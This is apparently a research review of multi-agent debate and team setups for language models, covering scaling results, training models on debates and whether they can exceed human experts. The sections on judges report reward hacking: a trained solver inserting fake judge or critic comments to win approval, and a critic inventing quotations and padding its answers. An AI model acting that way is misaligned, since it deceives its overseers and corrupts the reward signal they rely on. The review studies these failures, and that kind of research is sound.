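| Agents | Mathematics | Problems with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

With six agents instead of two, debate produces 16 more correct answers out of 500 in mathematics and 18 more on the problems with pictures. Neither score rises smoothly as agents are added.

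A majority vote without debate achieved nearly all of this gain. On the same mathematics problems, a vote among five independent answers scored 56.8%, one question fewer than the five-agent debate. On the problems with pictures, the vote scored 67.0% and the five-agent debate 66.4%. A single step-by-step answer scored 47.8% in mathematics, so most of the improvement there came from having several answers rather than from discussing them. Nguyen and colleagues also found a modest gain from adding agents, which they compare to the benefit of sampling more answers.

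Adding agents also increases computation faster in debate than in voting. If $n$ agents all read each other's answers, they read $n(n-1)$ answers per round, which is 6 for three agents and 30 for six. Going from three agents to six therefore multiplies the reading by five, while a vote only requires twice as many written answers.

*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why larger groups might even do worse on hard questions. In its model, an agent that has read $N_e$ wrong answers gives the right one with probability $e^{-\alpha N_e}$, where $\alpha$ measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and two-thirds of the opening answers are wrong, each agent in a group of three reads two wrong answers and has a 67% chance of being right. In a group of nine, each agent reads six wrong answers and has a 30% chance.

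The proportion of wrong answers is the same in both groups. The larger group does worse, even though it has three right answers instead of one, because right answers have no effect in the model. An agent that weighed both right and wrong answers might do no worse in a larger group, so this prediction depends heavily on the assumption that right answers don't help.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried up to nine agents on tasks that involve using tools. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked earlier. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns that different kinds of team took:

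$$\text{turns} = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so if the total budget is fixed, each agent in a larger team can do much less reasoning.

### A team that shares its results

Park and colleagues found much larger gains with teams whose agents share results while they work. All agents in a team receive the same instructions, and none is in charge. Each agent first claims a numbered slot and writes down its planned approach, which it must change if an agent in a lower-numbered slot has already chosen the same one.

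The agents add their findings to a shared log as they work, with evidence that lets others reproduce them. They keep separate records of scores and of evidence against particular ideas. An agent should normally switch to another's approach only when a measured result is clearly better, and its version should still differ in at least one way. These rules are meant to keep the whole team from following the first promising idea.

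The agents also have instructions to spend part of their effort trying to disprove the leading idea, so the teams do some criticism, although no agent has to defend an assigned side. Park and colleagues did not measure how much this criticism contributed.

Their ARC-AGI-3 experiment used the benchmark's 25 public games, each with six to ten levels. Every agent played its own copy of a game, so teammates could help each other only by sharing what they had learned. On each level, an agent could take up to five times as many actions as the benchmark's figure for first-time human players. Park and colleagues ran 64 solo trials per game, and 20 per game for teams of three and of five, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

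| Agents | Average share of trials that solved the whole game |
|---|---|
| 3 independent agents | 1.4% |
| Team of 3 | 4.6% |
| 13 independent agents | 4.7% |
| 5 independent agents | 2.2% |
| Team of 5 | 8.0% |
| 33 independent agents | 8.1% |

A team of three did about as well as 13 independent agents (4.3 times its size), and a team of five matched 33 (6.6 times its size). Park and colleagues take this rising multiplier as a sign that the gains compound.

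The average team member also played better, so the improvement did not come only from having more chances at a lucky run. On a measure that compares an agent's actions with those of human players, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, compared with 3.8% for the average independent agent and 8.8% for the best of five independent agents.

### How solid is the multiplier?

Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. On FT09, success rose from 39.9% for five independent agents to 100% for the team. On LP85, it rose from 0% to 65%. On two other games, it rose from 7.8% to 20% and 15%.

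The 7.8% is 5/64, so exactly one of the 64 solo runs succeeded on each of those two games. The solo baseline is therefore based on eight successes in 1,600 runs, six of them on FT09. Under the best@k formula, 33 independent agents would solve FT09 99% of the time, each of the two games with one success 52% of the time, and LP85 never. The average over the 25 games is 8.1%.

The figure of 33 independent agents is a rough estimate, because a different outcome in a single run would have changed it considerably. If one of the two lone successes had been a failure, it would have taken all 64 independent agents to match the team of five. If one more solo run had succeeded on either of those games, 26 would have been enough. The multiplier was also measured at only two team sizes, which is weak evidence that gains keep compounding as teams grow.

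The result on LP85 is more reliable, since teams succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and solo agents in none of 64, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. Teams of five also got further on average than five independent agents in 18 of the 25 games. They did worse in the other seven, by at most 0.85 of a level.

The team of five matched the pool of 33 independent agents only near the end of a game. They got within one level of the end about equally often, and within two levels about equally often, but the pool got within three levels 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the team. Communication seems to have helped most with the last, hardest levels.

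The software also made any agent that got too far ahead wait for its slowest teammate. While waiting, the agent could not act in the game but could read the others' notes and think. Solo agents had no such pauses, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sharing notes from that of stopping to study them. Because the results come from one model, it is also unclear whether the multiplier would be as large for a stronger model that rarely gets stuck on these games.

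### Adding computing or dividing it

Teams of three and five agents used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But the larger pools of independent agents that matched the teams' results used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams did.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a single agent could match a team of five if it ran for longer. On two games, LP85 and SB26, they gave the agent five times the usual number of actions, the same total as the team. The agent never finished SB26, while the team finished it in 15% of trials. The agent also did far worse than the team on LP85.

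The team's advantage disappeared when five agents had to split the number of actions usually given to one, because each had too few to discover anything worth sharing. With this limit, no team got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and a single agent with all the actions did better on both.

The same overhead slows teams early in ordinary runs, because agents have to spend time reading and coordinating before the log contains much that can help them. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. In the contest to shrink a digit-recognition program, the team trailed for about the first hour.

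### One agent's idea in another's hands

The packing experiment shows what the agents gained from the log once they had enough time. In the record run, the first methods placed each piece as low as possible and stalled at a score near 0.80. Agent 1 then proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells. Its own program was slow, and the score barely improved for half an hour.

Agent 2 rebuilt the method from agent 1's message without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. The score passed 0.90. Agent 3 then added a bonus for touching the walls of the box, and further refinements raised the score to the record of 0.945.

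The strongest solo agent also tried to maximise contact, and other teams considered the same wider search but struggled to keep it within the time limit. The winning team's advantage was that a second agent took over a good idea after the first had failed to make it work.

Longer runs with larger teams did not beat this record. With up to 72 hours to work, a team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.922, while the best of 12 solo runs with that model scored 0.893. With Sonnet 4.6, the team's score was 0.910 and the best of 12 solo runs scored 0.891. But the record was the best of 20 short team runs, while each long result was the better of only two. That is too few long runs to tell whether the extra days or a fourth agent helped.

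In the digit-recognition contest, agent 1's first design was not accurate enough. Agent 1 then switched to a network that reuses the same small set of filters nine times, which saves space because the program stores them only once. The other three agents adopted this design within ten minutes and then worked on different parts of it.

Much later, agent 1 had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was already 1,970. A solo agent might have abandoned the larger version, but agent 1 combined it with a smaller final layer from agent 2 and got down to 1,959 bytes. Agent 2 then saved two more bytes by reordering some of the stored numbers. The team had passed the best-known human solution after about 20 hours. The four solo runs levelled off between roughly 3,000 and 5,000 bytes.

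The gains compounded in the sense that each improvement built on earlier ones by other agents. But the evidence is a single team run compared with only four solo agents.

### Why progress has to be checkable

Park and colleagues call the mechanism "verified progress sharing". Once a score confirms one agent's improvement, every agent can build on it without rediscovering it.

Suppose a task has two stages. Alice would need one hour for the first and nine for the second, and Bob would need the reverse. Working separately, each takes ten hours. If they share their progress, Alice finishes the first stage in an hour and Bob finishes the second an hour later, so the task takes two hours.

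More generally, let $X_{ij}$ be the time that agent $i$ needs for stage $j$. Then

$$T_{\text{independent}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}.$$

A team needs only one quick agent at each stage, whereas independent agents need one that is quick at the whole task. In this model, a team is never slower, because sharing has no drawbacks and any agent can continue from another's result. The early losses on ARC-AGI-3 show that sharing has drawbacks in practice.

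The benefit of sharing discoveries depends on how many stages a task has. Suppose a task takes one agent ten days on average, discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, and five agents have five days. If the task has ten equal stages, a team that shares each discovery finishes in time more than 99.9% of the time, while at least one of five independent agents finishes only about 15% of the time. If the whole task is a single discovery, the team and the independent agents both succeed 92% of the time. That discovery may well come early, but sharing doesn't help because the agents have nothing to share until one of them has made it.

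Sharing also helps less if it makes the agents think alike. In the model, five agents pursuing only two distinct lines of search count as a team of two.

This could explain why teams did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, more than the 52.5% for one agent but slightly less than the 62.4% for the better of two independent attempts. The official grader runs only after the agents have finished, and the tests they can use while working may be incomplete. For example, in a task that asks for a matrix's largest eigenvalue, the available test checks that the answer is an eigenvalue but not that it is the largest. An agent whose wrong answer passes this test may lead its teammate to adopt it.

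The shortfall was small, about one and a half tasks, and each task had only two team trials. The comparison also favoured the independent agents because the grader could pick the better of their two results, while a team had to submit one.

The explanation also fits the exam questions. Agents debating them are usually looking for a single answer and get no score along the way, so they may replace a right answer as readily as a wrong one. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, debate overtook voting.

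Park and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and Terminal-Bench differs from packing and the games in many ways besides the quality of its feedback. A cleaner test would give teams the same packing task with and without access to the scores.

Also, a rising score is informative only if it measures something other than the agents' opinions. Google's research system Co-Scientist gives its hypotheses higher Elo ratings the longer it runs, but AI compares the hypotheses to produce those ratings.

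### Tasks that agents can divide

Kim and colleagues' study covers a wider range of work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, drawn from nine models and six sets of tasks. In one structure, agents debate until they agree. In another, a coordinator assigns work to the others and combines their findings. The table shows average success rates on five of the sets.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Coordinator |
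|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulatory reports, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations, with little need to wait for each other. Crafting an item in Minecraft may take only three steps (looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item), but each step depends on the one before. Teams of agents therefore used much of their limited budget to coordinate work that one agent could have done directly.

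Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, because these large gains and losses nearly cancel out. The study also does not compare debate with a majority vote, because its teams of independent agents joined their answers together instead of voting.

Kim and colleagues propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results for software and Minecraft fit this rule, but two others don't. Debate helped with office tasks even though a single agent already succeeded on 62.9% of them, and on Terminal-Bench, adding a coordinator lowered the success rate from a single agent's 34.4% to 27.8%. The threshold also comes from only six sets of tasks, including Terminal-Bench, and the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for results on the same set being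 related.

Kim and colleagues' less favourable results may partly reflect a small computing budget. They gave a team the same total computing as a single agent, so each member had less, and an average trial used only 4,800 reasoning tokens. Park and colleagues gave each team member a full allowance, and their teams on ARC-AGI-3 took the lead only after about 400,000 tokens per agent. Most of Kim and colleagues' teams may never have reached the point where coordination starts to help. The financial tasks show that coordination can help much sooner when agents can work on separate parts from the start.

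## Can training on debates carry a model past human experts?

The debates described so far leave the models' weights unchanged, so nothing the agents work out carries over to the next question. If agents reach better answers by debating than alone, developers could preserve the gains by training the model on those answers, then have copies of the improved model debate again and repeat the cycle. Each generation would build on the previous one, and the models might eventually surpass the people who wrote the original training text.

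### How AlphaZero improved by playing itself

The precedent is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from $-1$ for a loss to $1$ for a win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through about 800 continuations. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of the search that went to move $a$. These shares were usually a better guide to good play than the network's own probabilities, because the search looked ahead.

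The program played both sides to the end of the game, and the rules gave the result $z$, which was $1$, $0$ or $-1$. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The squared term makes the network better at predicting results, and the sum pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. The next search then started from a better network and found better moves. After about four hours on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a chess program that no human player could match.

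This worked because the search found better moves than the network alone and because the rules determined the winner without error. Whether a position is checkmate doesn't depend on how confidently the loser played.

In debate training, the exchange between agents replaces the search, and a judge or a vote replaces the rules. Both substitutes are weaker, because debate often does no better than a vote among separate answers, and judges make mistakes.

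### What a judge's mistakes teach

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the model's ordinary attempts are correct 60% of the time. The judge then accepts an ordinary attempt with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

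If the model finds a trick that gets wrong solutions accepted 70% of the time, training will favour the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking. Random mistakes in judging would do less harm, because correct solutions would still receive more reward on average.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge who accepts a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while one who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. They did no training themselves, but found that adding a critic reduced the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. The critic did not help the judge in the other two.

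### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael used self-play to train a small Llama model to defend assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates.

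Self-play raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training did not reward debaters for defending the right answer. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story. When the researchers instead trained an adviser to persuade the judge without an opponent, the adviser quoted less and the judge became no more accurate.

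The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading arguments from advisers for each side who had not seen each other's work. Judges were just as accurate when each debater gave one speech and could not reply. Because the debaters defended assigned answers, the experiment could not show whether training had made the model better at finding answers.

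Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique of it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether Alice's answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model without Bob, and with rewards based on the correct answers.

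| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge model solved only 66.7% of these problems, so all three versions surpassed it. A model can therefore learn to do better than its judge, even without a debate. Bob's critiques raised the peak by about two points, closing 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. This estimate comes from only three runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with correct answers.

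The difference was larger later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without Bob it peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Staying near the peak would matter most on questions with no known answers, where developers could not tell when to stop training.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

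Such tricks also transfer easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model's skill at persuading the judge carried over to unseen problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular ones.

### A critic can exploit the judge too

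In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. The researchers had to cap his critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how fully he can explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy rose almost to its level with the normal judge.

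In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate some of this behaviour. As in the original proposal for judged debate, only Alice's opening solution matters after training, and Bob's role is to test it as hard as possible. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will teach a model to exploit the judge's flaws unless something counteracts this, as an opponent may do.

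Carro and colleagues mention another project with a similar outcome, in which training with a weaker judge made answers to math problems more accurate but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

The judge can also prevent a capable critic from being useful. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob, the critic, using correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for it, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers think the judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict.

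### Training on the group's answer

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a judge or an answer key. Agents first debate each question until they agree, and if they run out of rounds, a majority vote decides the answer. A single model then trains on the same questions. It earns two points for matching the group's answer, and up to half a point each for correct formatting and for brevity.

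The table shows accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of harder variations on school mathematics problems.

| Model | One agent before training | Three-agent debate | One agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
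| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

Training raised accuracy by an average of 8.92 percentage points. Each trained model working alone also beat a three-agent debate, using a fraction of the compute per question. On two easier sets of questions, the average gain was only about three points, and one model got worse at school mathematics.

It is unclear how much of this came from argument. Models trained on every question scored 4.4 points higher on average than models trained only on questions where the agents had disagreed and criticised each other. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but the undebated questions clearly helped. The main comparisons were with the untrained model and with ordinary debate, so they do not show whether training on a plain majority vote would have worked as well.

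When training rewards agreement, it also gives full reward to any mistake that most copies share, which makes the mistake more common.

### Giving debate a positive drift

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu and colleagues take their rewards from known answers instead. They extend the martingale model, in which agents that only count each other's answers do not improve on average. Besides counting the $n$ answers it reads, an agent now adds $m$ points to its tally according to its own critique of the arguments, and can be expected to give $b$ of them to the right answer. If its total tally was $A$ and its belief in the right answer was $p$, its expected new belief is

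$$p + \frac{b - mp}{A + m + n}.$$

An agent with a tally of 3 to 2 for the right answer has $p = 0.6$. It reads five answers and adds two points of critique, of which 1.6 go to the right answer. The numerator is $1.6 - 2 \times 0.6 = 0.4$ and the denominator is $5 + 5 + 2 = 12$, so its belief should rise from 0.60 to about 0.63. If the critique has the same advantage of 0.4 in the next round, it adds only 0.02, because the tally has grown. With a constant advantage, the total gain therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

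To train this skill, Liu and colleagues have a model answer each problem eight times, then show it two of those responses and ask it to answer again. The best version uses responses that give the two most common answers. Both the first answers and the later ones get a reward of $+1$ if correct and $-1$ if wrong.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. It compares this method with reinforcement learning on the same problems without debate.

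| Model | Ordinary training, vote of five | Ordinary training, debate | Self-debate training, vote of five | Self-debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

With the largest model, debate scored slightly below a vote before training and nearly five points above it afterward. This is good evidence that models can learn to use each other's reasoning better. But each debate used ten answers, while each vote used only five. When the same trained model gave 32 separate answers per problem on three of the sets and four on the other, votes averaged 65.0%, so more independent attempts are still a strong alternative.

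Each reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so models aren't rewarded for being persuasive. The method therefore shares AlphaZero's main advantage, but it works only on problems whose answers somebody knows or a program can check.

### Do the gains continue over generations?

AlphaZero trained for hundreds of thousands of steps against an opponent that improved along with it, but the debate experiments have tested at most two separate generations.

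Srivastava and colleagues ran a second cycle of debate and training, but nearly all the benefit came from the first. The largest further gain was 0.8 points, and several models got worse. The smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus, though it still did far better than before any training. The researchers attribute such losses to forgetting, in which new training damages a model's existing abilities. Forgetting was worst in the smallest models, and sampling answers at a lower temperature reduced it. But a lower temperature also reduces the variation that debate between copies of a model depends on.

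Arnesen and colleagues also ran two cycles. The second cycle restarted from the model as it was before self-play and used the data from both cycles. They reported results only from that final run, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the gains shrank.

In the DeepMind experiment, Alice and Bob debated continuously as their shared model changed, rather than in separate generations. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Both debaters could have kept improving without changing the win rate, so Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages. Alice seemed to stop improving around when accuracy levelled off, and Bob had stopped earlier. The researchers do not know why accuracy stayed below the level reached with correct answers.

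### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even a perfect source of rewards may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after training in which a program checks the answers. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, which is the same as best@k when answers are either right or wrong.

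The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy per attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems if given 256 attempts at each, while the trained model can solve only one.

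Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution per problem. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend a model's range in this study. The distilled model stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts. Debate might do the same if a group of agents could find solutions that one copy almost never reaches. The debate-training experiments mainly reported the accuracy of single answers, votes or judges, which is not enough to determine whether this happened.

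*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training tends to stay within a model's existing range. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful solution to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts during training, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 0.1%. The paper argues that a curriculum can extend the range, and it sorts problems by how often the model solves them.

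Other replies found that ordinary training can add abilities too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, so the overall score didn't show the gains. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems it failed, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

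Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw both effects in *Ring-Zero*, where they trained a trillion-weight model. Early in training, the model solved a growing number of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. That number then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They conclude that training first unlocks dormant abilities and then makes them reliable, with knowledge from the original training text as "a rigid upper bound". The plateau fits this view, but one training run cannot establish that the bound is rigid.

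Research on what happens inside the models is also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since the papers examined different things.

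A model could surpass experts even if training only made its existing abilities more reliable. For example, a base model might be able to produce a proof that no mathematician has found, but only once in 100,000 attempts. If it learned to produce such proofs regularly, it would be far more useful, whether or not the ability counts as new. Similarly, AlphaZero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so it could have played a brilliant game by chance.

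Training can make a model's rare successes common only if there is a way to recognise them. A proof checker can verify a formal proof that no expert has seen, but a judge may reward a wrong answer that is argued more persuasively. The debate-training experiments did not test whether a judge can recognise correct answers that people don't already know, because they used reading questions, science questions and mathematics problems with known answers.

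## How can one test whether a solution was absent from the training data?

A model that gives a correct answer may have worked it out or read it during training. A high score on questions with known answers cannot show which. A claim of discovery therefore requires investigating where the answer came from.

A solution can be missing from a model's training data even if it has been published, for example in a book that nobody has scanned. Training data can also include unpublished solutions. If a mathematician pastes a draft into a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy and train later models on it.

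### Why absence is hard to show

The companies that build the leading models keep their training text secret, so outsiders cannot search it. Even with the full text, a searcher could miss an answer written in a different form. A search for "8,633 = 89 × 97" would not find a table that lists 97 as the largest prime factor of 8,633, or a sentence in French that gives both factors. Results in advanced mathematics are even harder to search for, because two equivalent theorems can appear to be about different objects and share no vocabulary.

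Agents with web access can also read material that appeared after their training ended, so testers need a record of every page the agents opened. And a solution may be the first to combine two published results, in which case a search would find each result but not the combination.

### Searching text and controlling dates

A few developers publish their training text, including the Allen Institute for AI for its OLMo models. Searching that text can rule out an exact copy or a close paraphrase, but it may miss heavily reworded or equivalent answers. The method works only for these open models, and the most striking results came from other models.

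Testers can also use questions that nobody had answered in print by the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. If the cutoff is accurate, that text contains no published answer. But developers may add newer material in later stages of training, and researchers often describe their results in talks and preprints long before a journal publishes them. If the agents can search the web, testers have to limit them to a copy of the web saved before the answer appeared.

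Researchers can train a model only on text from before a given year, then test it on later discoveries. A model trained on text up to 1904 could not have read Albert Einstein's 1905 argument that light comes in packets of energy. But collections of old texts contain misdated documents and modern introductions that mention later events. The person who writes the question also knows the answer and may reveal most of it, for example by asking "Could light come in packets?" If the model fails, it may simply have had too little text to learn from.

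Testers can also build new tasks, as ARC-AGI-3 did with its games, since nobody can have published a solution to a task before it existed. But a new task may differ from an old one only in appearance, and once people post solutions online, later models can train on them. Success on a new task is also weak evidence of surpassing experts, who have had no reason to work on it.

Questions with unpublished answers avoid that last problem, because specialists have already found them worth solving. In the First Proof project of 2026, mathematicians posted research questions whose answers they had not published. They first tested the questions on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data, and set a one-week limit, which was probably too short for people to solve the problems without AI. Even so, somebody soon found an online solution to the question that Martin Hairer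 had contributed.

### A secret about bacteria

The best-known test with an unpublished result comes from biology and involves phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most tails fit only one species or even one strain, so the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect.

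Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that exploit phages to spread. One family, capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), can make capsids but not tails. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species, including one found in seven species from five genera. The researchers wanted to know how it had crossed between them.

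He and colleagues found that bacteria release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, these capsids join spare tails from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which bacteria receive the DNA. To test this, they mixed capsids from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from phages that infect *E. coli*.

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, who led the work, kept it secret while they prepared a patent. Before publishing it, they tested Co-Scientist, Google's system of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (Horizons, 2025) reports that the system received their research question and their paper's introduction and reference list. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from diverse phages to reach more hosts. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*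 (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a match for the mechanism the laboratories had confirmed.

### How much the earlier papers gave away

The obvious objection is that the group had already published much of the answer. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) gave the key step in its title. The paper also reported cf-PICIs in very different bacteria and gave two possible explanations. Either the elements could infect an exceptionally broad range of hosts, or they were very old and had evolved separately within each group of bacteria.

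| Idea | In the 2023 paper? | In Co-Scientist's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take tails from phages | Yes | Yes |
| Tails from different phages let them enter different species | Partly, as a possible broad host range | Yes |
| Capsids leave the cell without tails and join them outside | No | No |

Biologists had long known that a phage's tail determines which bacteria it can infect. Someone who combined that fact with the 2023 paper could reach the idea in the middle row. Co-Scientist could search the literature, so it did not matter whether the paper was in the model's training data. The reference list probably pointed to the paper too.

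In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés agrees that the pieces were public but says his group had them for years and still missed the answer. The group assumed that every particle leaving an infected cell already had both a capsid and a tail, although decades earlier other researchers had produced infective particles by mixing capsids from one culture with tails from another. Penadés argues that Co-Scientist succeeded because it lacked the specialists' bias.

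But Co-Scientist did not identify the mistaken assumption. It proposed that the capsids could use different tails, but not that they left the cell with no tails. When the researchers asked how the particles would form, Penadés says, "the reply was crap." The system had usefully connected published facts but had missed a step in the unpublished discovery.

The wording of the question may also have helped. Asking how cf-PICIs spread across species implies that they do spread, which favours one of the two explanations from 2023. The researchers also already knew the answer, so their introduction may have emphasised the facts that led to it.

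The researchers gave the same information to seven other AI systems, and none suggested that capsids might interact with different tails. However, *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post on the microbial ecology blog thinkmicrobe, points out that Co-Scientist worked for several days and the others for minutes. Its advantage could have come from more computing, better searches or the criticism between its agents, and one cannot tell which from this comparison.

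A stronger test would repeat the question without access to the 2023 paper and with an introduction written by someone who did not know the answer. In 2025, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that outside scientists could not easily replicate the study because it took many resources and they would have to work with Google.

Another of Co-Scientist's suggestions was that cf-PICIs might also move by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. Penadés says the group had never considered this and has begun to test it. The researchers did not have this idea, so they could not have hinted at it in the prompt. If experiments confirm it, it may become better evidence of novelty than the famous match.

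Nobody can reuse the original question as a clean test because its answer is now public. Horizons described the tail mechanism in June 2025, five months before the journal issue that carried the full paper. A tester who went by the issue date would wrongly assume that the answer was not yet public during those five months.

### "Open" problems with published answers

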